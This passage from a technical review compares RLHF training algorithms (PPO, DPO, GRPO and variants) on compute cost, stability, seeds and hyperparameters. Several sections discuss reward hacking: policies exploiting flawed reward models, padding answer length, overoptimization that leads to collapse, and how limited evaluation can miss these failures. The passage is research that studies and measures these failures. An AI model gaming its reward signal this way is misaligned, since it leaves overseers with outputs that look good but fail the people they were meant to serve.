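| 13B (32) | 61% | 5% | 32% | 2% | 609 s |
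| 34B (32) | 47% | 21% | 29% | 2% | 1,526 s |
| 70B (32) | 50% | 7% | 40% | 2% | 4,489 s |

Removing the value model would shorten the updates but not the time spent generating answers, so it would cut memory use by a larger fraction than training time.

Training time also depends heavily on the software. With the 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of GPUs, a tuned version of DeepSpeed-Chat took 855 seconds, 69% of it spent on generation. In Sheng and colleagues' tests of PPO, their system was on average 3.7 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat, 3.3 times as fast as OpenRLHF and 12.5 times as fast as NeMo-Aligner. NeMo-Aligner did not cache earlier tokens, and generation took up to 81% of its time. Developers have an incentive to show their own system at its best, but differences this large suggest that some of PPO's reputation for heavy compute use came from early software.

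### Longer answers and idle GPUs

Newer measurements mostly show generation taking an even larger share. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports more than 68% for the four-model PPO workflow. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% for reasoning models with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and says a 32-billion-parameter model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes to generate one batch. Rollouts are slower still for agents that interact with software. In *PEARL* (2026), rollouts took 81.8% of the training time for an 8-billion-parameter agent, even with four times as many GPUs for rollouts as for updates.

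The share depends heavily on answer length. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured 49% on ordinary production prompts and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. Earlier studies they cite give figures from about 70% to over 90%.

Uneven answer lengths waste a lot of this time. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the longest 1% of answers can be more than ten times as long as the median. Suppose a batch has 99 answers of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000. If the system waits for the last answer before starting new ones, it uses only about 11% of its token-generation capacity.

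*OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the waiting by sending each answer to the reward model in chunks while the policy is still generating it. It also starts a few more answers than it needs, updates the policy on the first ones to finish, and carries the rest over to the next round. With a 7-billion-parameter policy on eight H200 GPUs, the two changes together cut the time to reach the same reward from 4,300 minutes to 2,300, or from about 573 GPU-hours to 307.

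### Training on answers from an older policy

Asynchronous systems keep generating rollouts while the policy updates, so some rollouts come from an earlier version of the policy. DORA, built at the Chinese company Meituan, runs several policy versions at once, lets each rollout finish under the version that started it, and limits how old a version may be. In tests it was up to 2.12 times as fast as synchronous training and converged equally well. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that nearly all of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning tasks now use asynchronous training.

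This saving can make training more sensitive to its settings. With rollouts from an older policy, the ratios already differ from 1 when a round begins, so clipping can take effect from the first step. The form of the KL penalty matters too. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested four forms on mathematics problems in highly asynchronous training. Training was stable with one estimate of the KL divergence in the reward, as in PPO, or with a different estimate in the loss. It was unstable when either estimate was used in the other's place, or when there was no penalty.

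Findings differ on whether old rollouts harm training. Yan and colleagues found that rollouts five versions old slowed learning and lowered the final quality. *AsyncFlow* (2025) found almost no difference in reward between synchronous and asynchronous training of a 7-billion-parameter model, possibly because its rollouts were less out of date. Both studies judged the result mainly by the reward that training maximises, which is enough to show that a faster system optimises equally well but would not reveal a change in reward hacking.

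Gholipour and colleagues propose a better measure, the resources needed to first reach a target quality. A method can reduce this total by using fewer resources per rollout or by needing fewer rollouts. Of the 80 methods they compared, only 12 were reported to do both.

### The price of a search for settings

A typical PPO run took Singhal and colleagues 16 hours on two GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. Their setup used relatively little compute, with a 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA, 8-bit weights and a limit of 156 tokens per answer. A full grid search over five hyperparameters with three values each has 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which would take 7,776 GPU-hours, or 162 days on those two GPUs. Running three random seeds per combination would raise the total to 23,328 GPU-hours.

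Larger models make such a grid unrealistic for most teams. Yao and colleagues estimate that a single PPO run costs $290 for a model with 13 billion parameters and $1,620 for one with 66 billion, at 2023 cloud prices. At those rates, 243 runs would cost about $70,000 for the smaller model and $394,000 for the larger. These estimates are low because the answers had only 256 tokens and the reward model had only 350 million parameters.

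Few teams would run the full grid. Changing one setting at a time from a starting recipe takes 11 runs, or 352 GPU-hours, but it misses interactions between settings, such as the clip range and the number of passes per batch. Singhal and colleagues found that β and batch size mattered most for stability, and a grid of just those two would take nine runs. Stopping bad runs early saves more compute. This works well against early collapse but less well against overoptimization, because true reward is usually still rising at the start of a run that later overoptimizes.

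Another approach is to tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. In ordinary training, maximal update parameterization (µP) adjusts the learning rate, starting weights and output scaling so that networks of different widths learn in a similar way. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that raising the embedding layer's learning rate gives a standard network almost the same benefit. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that µP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, is mainly what keeps learning similar across widths. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the best learning rate carried over between widths, but longer runs needed a smaller one.

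There is less evidence about reinforcement learning, which none of these three studies covers. Huang and colleagues successfully used the same learning rate for three model sizes. But Çağatan and Akgün's 2.8-billion-parameter policy was less stable than both the smaller and the larger one, so a test on a small model can miss a problem in a larger one.

β is harder to transfer because the best value depends on the reward model. A small policy with a small reward model may need a larger β than the final system. It might be better to shrink only the policy and keep the final reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for two policy sizes, and scoring took only 5% to 21% of the time in the OpenRLHF benchmarks, so most of the saving would remain. This is an inference from separate experiments, and it would not help with settings that depend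 on answer length.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

If each setting is run only once, a lucky run can look like a better setting. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write programs and found that accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.5 or less at 32 billion. If the standard deviation is 1 point, two single runs with identical settings will differ by 2 points or more about 16% of the time. With five seeds per setting, a 2-point difference between the averages would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

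The error bars in most papers reflect only the limited number of test questions, not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between runs was about twice as large. *SD-Search* (2026) trained each of three methods with five seeds and notes that supervised fine-tuning generally varies less than reinforcement learning.

Some claims need fewer runs than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons, accepts a single seed for a speed measurement that covers repeated batches, but not for a 2-point accuracy gain or a claim that a method is stable. If a recipe fails in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of succeeding, and three runs still have a 51% chance of all succeeding.

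### Does high cost lead to more reward hacking?

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) lists both reward hacking and computational cost as persistent challenges. The cost could make reward hacking worse if teams cut back on measures that would prevent or detect it, though it can't introduce a flaw into an existing reward model.

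There is some evidence that researchers economise. The audit of the Wen study had a tight budget and did not repeat the human evaluation, and Çağatan and Akgün used one seed per configuration. But these two cases don't show how practice would change if PPO were cheaper to run.

Evidence on the effects of such savings is uneven. It is strongest for reward models, because Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues varied the reward models while keeping PPO, and found that using larger reward models, or more of them, reduced overoptimization. Using a single reward model saves fairly little. Four extra reward models would add 56 GB to the 252 GB in the 7-billion-parameter example and, at the OpenRLHF timings, lengthen a step by at most 28%, not counting the extra compute needed to train them. DeepSpeed-Chat's 350-million-parameter reward model saves much more, but in Eisenstein and colleagues'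 experiments a single model of similar size was the easiest to exploit.

Experiments show that evaluation without human judges can miss reward hacking. A team that relied only on curves like those of Zheng and colleagues would not have noticed it. Wen and colleagues allowed human judges three minutes per answer. At that rate, judging 250 answers takes up to 12.5 hours, and doing so for each of 243 models in a grid would take up to about 3,000 hours. Singhal and colleagues paid about $3.50 per 100 answers for a simulated judge, but it rated a policy trained only on length about as highly as one trained on a learned reward. More human evaluation would not catch everything either, since Wen and colleagues' readers accepted more wrong answers after PPO.

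Some evidence suggests that training with more than one seed can reveal reward hacking that a single run would miss. Huang and colleagues noticed badly overoptimized summaries in two of their 1-billion-parameter runs, and someone who trained only once might have missed the problem. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), changing only the seed could change a model's harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82, though this was in supervised fine-tuning, not PPO. Neither study measured how often extra seeds reveal an exploit that the first run missed.

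The link from compute cost to reward hacking through batch size is only an inference. Noisier updates from small batches might move the policy away from the reference model without improving its answers, but the failures Lin and colleagues describe were collapses, not reward hacking.

Limited compute can also reduce reward hacking. A team with little compute may stop while true reward is still rising, whereas a faster system would let it train past the peak. Extra runs can also do harm if the team chooses among them by proxy reward. More efficient PPO would therefore help only if teams used the freed compute for better reward models or independent evaluation. One could test this by giving several teams or automated searches different compute budgets, letting each choose a final policy without access to the true reward, and scoring those policies with a gold model.

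### Discarding answers with unreliable scores

At least one method reduces both computation and the harm from a flawed reward. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that their reward model's middling scores were less reliable than its high or low ones. Their method, PF-PPO, generates five answers to each prompt, ranks them by reward and trains on about two. One version favours the highest-scoring answer and a random other one, and another favours the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers.

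They tested it on programming with a 6.7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. Every method generated the same number of answers per round.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one answer per prompt | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO, all five answers | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PF-PPO, best answer only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
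| PF-PPO, best and random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| PF-PPO, best and worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

On HumanEval, PF-PPO reached about the same proxy reward as PPO trained on all five answers but solved more problems. This is good evidence that less of its reward came from errors in the score. Training on the best answer alone did badly, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because PPO also needs to learn from bad answers.

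Using two answers out of five cuts the computation for updates by 60% but leaves the computation for generation and scoring unchanged. At the OpenRLHF timings for a model with 7 billion parameters, this would shorten a step by about 22% with one pass over each batch, or about 38% with the three passes that Zhang and colleagues used on average. The saving would be much smaller for long reasoning, where generation takes most of the time.

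Zhang and colleagues also suggest a way to choose a filter without running PPO. They generate answers with the SFT model, apply each filter, and calculate R², which measures how well the rewards of the remaining answers predict their correctness. The best-and-worst filter had an R² of 0.952, compared with 0.886 for no filter and 0.454 for the best answer only. The paper gives two figures for the best-and-random filter, 0.922 and 0.841. If the lower figure is right, R² would have ranked this filter below no filter, even though it was the most successful on HumanEval.

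Less noise in the reward may not explain the whole gain. PF-PPO also beat ordinary PPO on two sets of school mathematics problems when the reward came from checking the final answer. The gains were 1.7 and 0.4 points, compared with 2.1 and 2.8 points with a learned reward model. In a broader test with a different model, it improved logical reasoning by 2.3 points but made almost no difference to programming. The programming table gives each method's best score during training, so it doesn't show whether PF-PPO would prevent a later decline.

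PF-PPO also depends on the highest scores being reliable. If the reward model gives an exploit the highest of the five scores, both successful versions are more likely to select it for training.

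## What the alternatives to PPO remove and what they keep

PF-PPO trains on fewer answers but keeps all four of PPO's networks. DPO, RLOO and GRPO save more by dropping some of them. RLOO and GRPO drop only the value model, while DPO also drops the reward model and needs no rollouts. All three compare answers to the same prompt, so they don't need to predict how well the policy usually does on that prompt.

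### Deriving DPO

The closed-form optimum gives the best policy for any reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* turns the formula around and solves for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same in both scores and cancels:

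$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The right-hand side contains only the probabilities that two language models assign to two answers. DPO puts the policy π in the place of π\* and minimises the average surprise at the labelers' choices, as reward-model training does:

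$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The policy now also serves as the reward model, scoring each response by β log(π/π_ref). At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so it predicts even odds for every pair. To predict a 73% chance that the labeler prefers y_w to y_l, it must score y_w higher by 1. At β = 0.1, this means raising the odds of y_w over y_l by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At β = 0.5, a factor of e², or about 7.4, is enough. β therefore still sets how far the policy moves from the reference model.

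The same algebra may explain some of PPO's instability. Suppose two answers score 9 and 7 on one prompt, and two others score 2 and 0 on another. Judged by raw score, both answers to the first prompt look excellent, though one is worse than the other. PPO trains a value model to estimate the typical score for each prompt, which can be difficult. DPO depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is 2 for both prompts.

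DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, so it can improve while both answers become less likely. If the log-ratio of the preferred answer falls by 1 and that of the rejected answer falls by 5, the preferred answer's lead grows by 4β. The lost probability goes to answers that may never have appeared in the data. Meta ran into this kind of problem, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two changes that made DPO more stable. One leaves formatting tokens out of the loss, and the other keeps the probability of the preferred answers from falling.

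Meta also repeated DPO over several rounds, mostly using recent preference pairs collected with the best models from earlier rounds. This kept the pairs close to what the current policy would write. The approach still requires generating and labeling new answers, but between training runs instead of during them.

### RLOO and GRPO on one group of answers

RLOO and GRPO keep the reward and the rollouts. The policy writes a group of k answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its score compares with the others:

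$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j,\qquad \hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

For four answers that score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87.

| Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

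Both methods normally apply each answer's advantage to all its tokens, so neither identifies which part of an answer was good. The RLOO advantages are 4/3 of each score's distance from the mean, so the main difference is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the scores were 2.9, 2.95, 3 and 3.15, the RLOO advantages would be 20 times smaller, but GRPO's would not change. A group whose scores differ only by noise therefore counts as much in GRPO as a group with one clearly better answer.

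*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes the advantage as the only difference between GRPO and PPO. The clipped loss is indeed the same, but the KL penalty also moves. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, takes the penalty out of the reward and puts it in the loss, so that it does not complicate the advantages. It also uses a form that is never negative:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1$$

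If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, GRPO's KL estimate for that token is 0.19, while PPO's log-ratio is 0.69. If the policy's probability is 0.1 instead, GRPO's estimate is 0.31 and the log-ratio is −0.69.

DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question and set the KL coefficient β to 0.04. It made only one update on each batch, so the clipping that GRPO takes from PPO had no effect in these runs.

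| | PPO | RLOO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes, or an automatic check | No |
| Rollouts during training | Yes | Several per prompt | Several per prompt | No |
| Clipping | Yes | Not in its basic form | Yes | No |
| Settings that go | — | λ, ε, everything about the value model | λ, everything about the value model | λ, ε, rollout settings, everything about the value model |
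| Settings that stay | — | Learning rate, β, batch size, sampling temperature | The same, and ε | Learning rate, β, batch size |
| Settings that appear | — | Group size | Group size, division by the spread, how to average over tokens | Which pairs to use, and how recent they are |

### Does a pretrained model need PPO's safeguards?

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that RLHF has little need for PPO's safeguards against noisy updates. Those safeguards come from tasks where a policy starts with random weights and one bad batch can ruin it. A language model enters RLHF after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so it already puts most of its probability on a few continuations. The researchers measured this in a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama model. After the first token of an answer, about 60% of the probability was on the most likely token and more than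 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They conclude that updates vary little from sample to sample, so there is little noise to remove and no good reason to accept the bias that the value model introduces.

To test this, they trained the Llama model on dialogue with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell at each lower value. They then turned off clipping for both the policy and the value model, and reward was no worse, perhaps slightly better. When clipping was on, it affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch for every combination of model and dataset.

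That figure partly reflects the training setup, which used two gradient steps per batch. Clipping cannot act on the first step, so it could not affect half of the updates. The result shows that clipping is unnecessary when training barely reuses its rollouts, which is narrower than the paper's claim about RLHF.

"Back to Basics" also questions whether PPO should treat each token as a separate action, since the reward model scores only whole answers. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, can treat the whole answer as one action. It raises the answer's probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, such as the average of all rewards so far. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as each answer's baseline.

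GPT-4 judged the trained policies' summaries against the dataset's reference summaries, and their dialogue answers against the answers people had preferred in the dataset. "PPO without clipping" below also drops the ratio and sets λ to 1.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| PPO without clipping, λ = 1 | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
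| REINFORCE with an average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Replacing the value model with a plain average gained between 0.3 and 3 points. Setting λ to 1 and removing the clip and the ratio gained between 2.8 and 20.3 points. Most of that gain probably came from λ, since clipping had made little difference. In these experiments, then, relying on the value model's intermediate predictions was a bigger weakness of PPO than having a value model at all. Comparing several answers to the same prompt brought a further gain but required more sampling.

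The size of PPO's shortfall is doubtful, especially on Llama. PPO's answers there averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four answers per prompt. Asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO policy answered only "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury", while the RLOO policies also gave advice. Such short answers suggest that the PPO run had gone wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues tried only two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, and used 10⁻⁶ for both, the lowest rate they tried for either. Zheng and colleagues had trained PPO stably at half that rate.

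The finding about λ has held up better. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's best-known reasoning model, found in its own comparison that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual λ of 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1. Still, VAPO's success with λ below 1 shows that intermediate predictions can help once the value model is repaired.

### Was cost the reason for the move?

The papers that made the alternatives to PPO popular mention its compute cost, which is commonly given as the reason PPO lost ground, but each paper also gives another reason.

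*Direct Preference Optimization* calls RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure" and says that training several models, and sampling from one of them throughout training, takes a lot of compute. It says DPO gets good results with little tuning. *DeepSeekMath* says PPO's value model "brings a substantial memory and computational burden" and is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 and reports that DPO "required less compute for large-scale models and performed better", especially at following instructions. *DeepSeek-R1* connects the tuning and compute problems. It says PPO's sensitivity to λ increases the compute needed, because finding the right value takes extra runs.

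These reasons are hard to separate because instability and complexity both raise the cost of training. Failed runs use compute, and complicated algorithms take people longer to debug. The stated reasons are also imperfect evidence of motives, since researchers introducing a method have an incentive to list all its advantages.

GRPO clearly saves memory, as the earlier totals for a 7-billion-parameter model show, but it doesn't clearly save computation. With 64 answers per question, a batch of 1,024 answers covers only 16 questions, and generation already takes up much of the training time. The case for DPO saving computation is much stronger, because DPO removes generation from the training loop.

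DeepSeek first used GRPO with a learned reward model, so automatic checks can't explain the method's origin, though they are sometimes credited with its rise. *DeepSeekMath* recommends comparing answers within a group because reward models learn from such comparisons. Automatic checks remove the reward model from both PPO and GRPO, so they don't by themselves favour GRPO, but they do make the value model a larger share of PPO's memory. If a team also drops the reference model, PPO trains two large networks and GRPO one, so GRPO's memory saving rises from 44% to half. Checks probably weaken the case for DPO more than the case for PPO, because a fixed set of pairs is much less attractive when new answers can be scored with almost no effort.

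Imitation also played a part. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1. A team that wanted to reproduce that success had a good reason to copy the algorithm, however much compute PPO needed. On this evidence, compute cost was a reason for the move away from PPO, and probably a major one, but more teams might have stayed with PPO if they had chosen λ well.

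### What open models use now

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, shows how quickly GRPO became the dominant algorithm. Skywork-OR1, Light-R1, DeepScaleR and Mini-R1 all used it. The exceptions include GPG, which used its own algorithm, and VC-PPO, the repaired version of PPO that Yuan and colleagues developed for long reasoning.

By 2026 many teams had moved on to variants of GRPO. ByteDance's DAPO is a common choice, and *Reasoning Curriculum* adopts it without a KL penalty. *APPO* (2026) lists the four changes in DAPO, which target lost variety and unstable training in GRPO:

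- a higher upper clip limit
- a filter that drops groups in which every answer scored the same
- a loss that averages over tokens instead of answers
- a reward adjustment for overlong answers

MiniMax trained its M1 model with CISPO, which caps the weight a ratio gives to an update instead of cutting the update off. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer.

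Researchers still use PPO with a value model mainly in work on long reasoning and agents. VAPO and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* are the best-known examples from 2025. *Start Classifying* (2026) keeps PPO's policy update but trains the value model by classification instead of regression. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found value-based methods more sample-efficient than methods that only average a group's rewards. The average reward of eight answers was a poor prediction for points partway through an answer.

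Training agents gives another reason to return to a value model. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO cannot train on a group until its last rollout ends. If four attempts at a task take 5, 6, 7 and 40 minutes, GRPO cannot compute any advantages until 40 minutes have passed, while a value model could supply the first after 5 minutes.

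### The new settings

Group size is the most obvious added hyperparameter. Suppose a program checks the answers and the policy solves a problem 5% of the time. A group of 8 then has a 66% chance of containing no correct answer, in which case all its scores are equal, its advantages are zero, and it provides no training signal. With 64 answers the chance is 4%. DAPO's filter keeps such groups out of the batch, but the system would still have to generate about three groups of 8 to get one it can use.

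Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each problem counts. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65, whereas if four are correct, each of those four gets an advantage of 1. GRPO therefore gives rare successes extra weight, which may help with hard problems but also gives extra weight to lucky guesses and to wrong answers that the checker accepts.

Either way of averaging the loss over tokens introduces a bias related to answer length. If one answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, the original GRPO gives both answers equal weight, so each token of the long one counts a tenth as much as each token of the short one. If the long answer is wrong, the update corrects its mistakes much more weakly. DAPO weights every token equally, so the long answer supplies 91% of the update. If that answer is correct, the update pushes the policy strongly towards long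 answers.

DAPO splits the clip range into separate lower and upper limits. It leaves the lower limit unchanged and raises the upper one, commonly to 28%. At that setting, the rare token in the earlier example needs 28 rounds instead of 38 to reach a probability of 0.1.

These choices seem to matter less when training starts from a stronger model. *SignalReasoner* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with GRPO, GSPO and GMPO, which takes the geometric mean of token ratios. When training started from the base model, reward fluctuated much more with GRPO than with the other two. The gap narrowed when training started from a supervised fine-tuned model. This fits Ahmadian and colleagues' argument that a policy with a strong start needs less protection against unstable updates.

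### Reusing old rollouts

PPO uses clipping so that training can reuse rollouts, and GRPO keeps the same clip. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) tested how much reuse GRPO can withstand. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty, and reused each batch up to 16 times. When training started from base models, GRPO collapsed at 8 reuses for the two smaller sizes and at 16 for the largest.

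Training could collapse when each batch was both split into as many as eight minibatches and reused four times, though neither change caused a collapse by itself. A team that tunes the two settings separately may therefore find each one safe and still see training collapse when it combines them.

Their alternative replaces the clip with a penalty that grows with the distance of the ratio from 1:

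$$\rho\,\hat A-\frac{|\hat A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho-1)^2$$

With an advantage of 1 and ε = 0.2, this objective is highest at a ratio of 1.2. At 1.3, PPO's clipped term has no gradient, whereas the penalty pushes the ratio back toward 1.2. Starting from base models, this version remained stable with 8 reuses at every size, but with 16 it became unstable for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. It also learned more slowly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models of those two sizes did worse than with GRPO, and more often left answers unfinished or switched to another language.

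Changing the clip may also affect reward hacking. With a learned reward model, answers grew longer under a clipped version of RLOO but not under the penalty. But the penalised policy also changed more slowly, so it may simply have had less time to exploit the reward.

### A catalogue of failures

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) lists 21 kinds of failure from runs on two eight-GPU machines. Nearly all of the runs used GRPO or a variant, with rewards from automatic checks. The last column of the table below follows from which parts of PPO each method keeps.

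| Failure | Warning sign | Verma's explanation | Possible in PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost variety | Entropy per token falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05 | Equal upper and lower clip limits | Yes |
| Zero advantages | Scores within each group become equal | Problems too easy or too hard | Not in this form |
| Padding | Length rises but accuracy does not | Averaging the loss over tokens | Yes |
| Drift | Training reward rises while test results fall | β too low | Yes |
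| Exploding ratios | Nearly every token reaches the clip limit | Expert networks change between updates | Yes |
| Late collapse | Sudden failure after a stable period | Learning rate never reduced | Yes |
| Immediate failure | Invalid loss, gradient norm near a million | GRPO's clip range used with GSPO | No |

Most of these failures come from parts that GRPO shares with PPO, so removing the value model could not have prevented them. The exploding ratios affect mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks. About 10% of the router's choices changed with each update, which made ratios for single tokens unreliable. Verma recommends GSPO for such models.

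GSPO uses a clip range of around 0.0003 instead of 0.2, because its ratio is a geometric mean over the whole answer and variations between single tokens largely cancel. Verma attributes an immediate failure with GSPO to using the larger value. That may not be the whole cause, because every ratio should be 1 on the first update unless the generation and training programs compute different probabilities.

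Saving compute on rollouts can make the generating model and the model being trained assign different probabilities to the same token. When Verma compressed the generating model's weights to 4 bits, one token's probability ratio was off by a factor of about 825, and 18.6% of tokens fell outside the clip range before any learning.

Stabilising a run could take several attempts. In the first version of a search agent, the policy lost its variety, and the next two versions overcorrected and became too random. The fourth raised the upper clip limit, which was not enough, and the swings came under control only when the fifth added another clipping rule. A 14-billion-parameter programming agent went through six versions. The last was stable for 146 steps but did not learn, apparently because the tasks were too hard for it. Verma attributes its stability to a decaying learning rate, but that version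 also changed the clipping rule, the KL penalty and the size of the learning rate, so any of these changes could be responsible.

Verma advises starting with problems that the model already solves 20% to 80% of the time, and names the learning-rate schedule and the clip range as the most sensitive settings. GRPO keeps both settings from PPO, so its users still have to tune them. Verma's account is one person's experience on a small budget, often with a single run per setting, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

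## Side-by-side comparisons of PPO and its alternatives

Verma's catalogue shows that GRPO can fail in many of the same ways as PPO, but it doesn't show which algorithm fails more often. That would require a comparison that changes only the algorithm and keeps the base model, data and reward fixed. Fu and colleagues came closest to this in a second set of experiments on reward shaping.

### Four algorithms on four base models

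One study compared PPO, GRPO, DPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C) on four base models. It trained a reward model from each base model and used about 43,000 helpfulness dialogues from Anthropic. Like PPO, A2C has a value model, but it uses a plain policy gradient without clipping. GPT-5-nano compared each policy's answers to 256 test prompts with the SFT model's answers.

The table covers the runs without reward shaping, with the win rate standing in for true quality.

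| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Hacked | Hacked, then collapsed (win rate down to 0.40) | Hacked mildly, late in the run | No hacking reported |
| Gemma2-9B | Hacked, then collapsed (win rate down to 0) | Hacked, then collapsed (win rate down to 0) | Hacked mildly, late in the run | No hacking reported; best final win rate |
| Llama3.1-8B | Hacked, then collapsed | Neither | Hacked (win rate from 0.68 to 0.52) | No hacking reported; win rate about 0.74 |
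| Qwen3-4B | Neither | Neither, but little improvement | Neither (win rate about 0.84) | No hacking reported; win rate about 0.77 |

All four collapses happened in methods with a value model, and reward hacking preceded each one. That order fits the paper's account of how extreme scores disrupt the value model. With A2C on Gemma2-2B, proxy reward rose from 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, and then proxy reward dropped to about 1.7 over the next 4,000 prompts.

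GRPO training never collapsed, but it still led to reward hacking. The win rate fell by 16 points, which is far too much to be chance on 256 prompts, where the sampling error is about 3 points. Removing the value model therefore doesn't eliminate reward hacking.

Fu and colleagues set the learning rate and training length separately for each combination, so the columns are less comparable than they look.

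| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 6×10⁻⁷, half the data | 3×10⁻⁷, half the data | 20×10⁻⁷, a fifth of the data |
| Gemma2-9B | 3×10⁻⁷, a tenth | 1.5×10⁻⁷, a tenth | 3×10⁻⁷, a tenth |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2×10⁻⁷, a tenth | 1×10⁻⁷, a tenth | 20×10⁻⁷, a tenth |
| Qwen3-4B | 2×10⁻⁷, a tenth | 1×10⁻⁷, a tenth | 40×10⁻⁷, a tenth |

On Llama3.1-8B, GRPO hacked the reward and A2C did not, but this may be only because GRPO's policy moved much further, since its learning rate was twenty times A2C's. On Gemma2-2B, GRPO's training stopped after about 8,600 prompts, before the point at which PPO began to hack, about 10,000 prompts.

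PPO and GRPO used the same learning rate and amount of data only on Gemma2-9B. There, GRPO showed mild reward hacking, while PPO collapsed completely, as did A2C at half the learning rate. This is the best evidence in the comparison that a value model can turn reward hacking into policy collapse. But it comes from one base model, and GRPO also samples several answers to each prompt, which makes its updates less noisy regardless of the quality of PPO's value model.

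Qwen3-4B showed no clear problems, even at GRPO's highest learning rate. Fu and colleagues suspect that this model's earlier training on reasoning made it more robust. Another possible explanation is a better reward model, since they trained each reward model from the matching base model.

### DPO overoptimizes too

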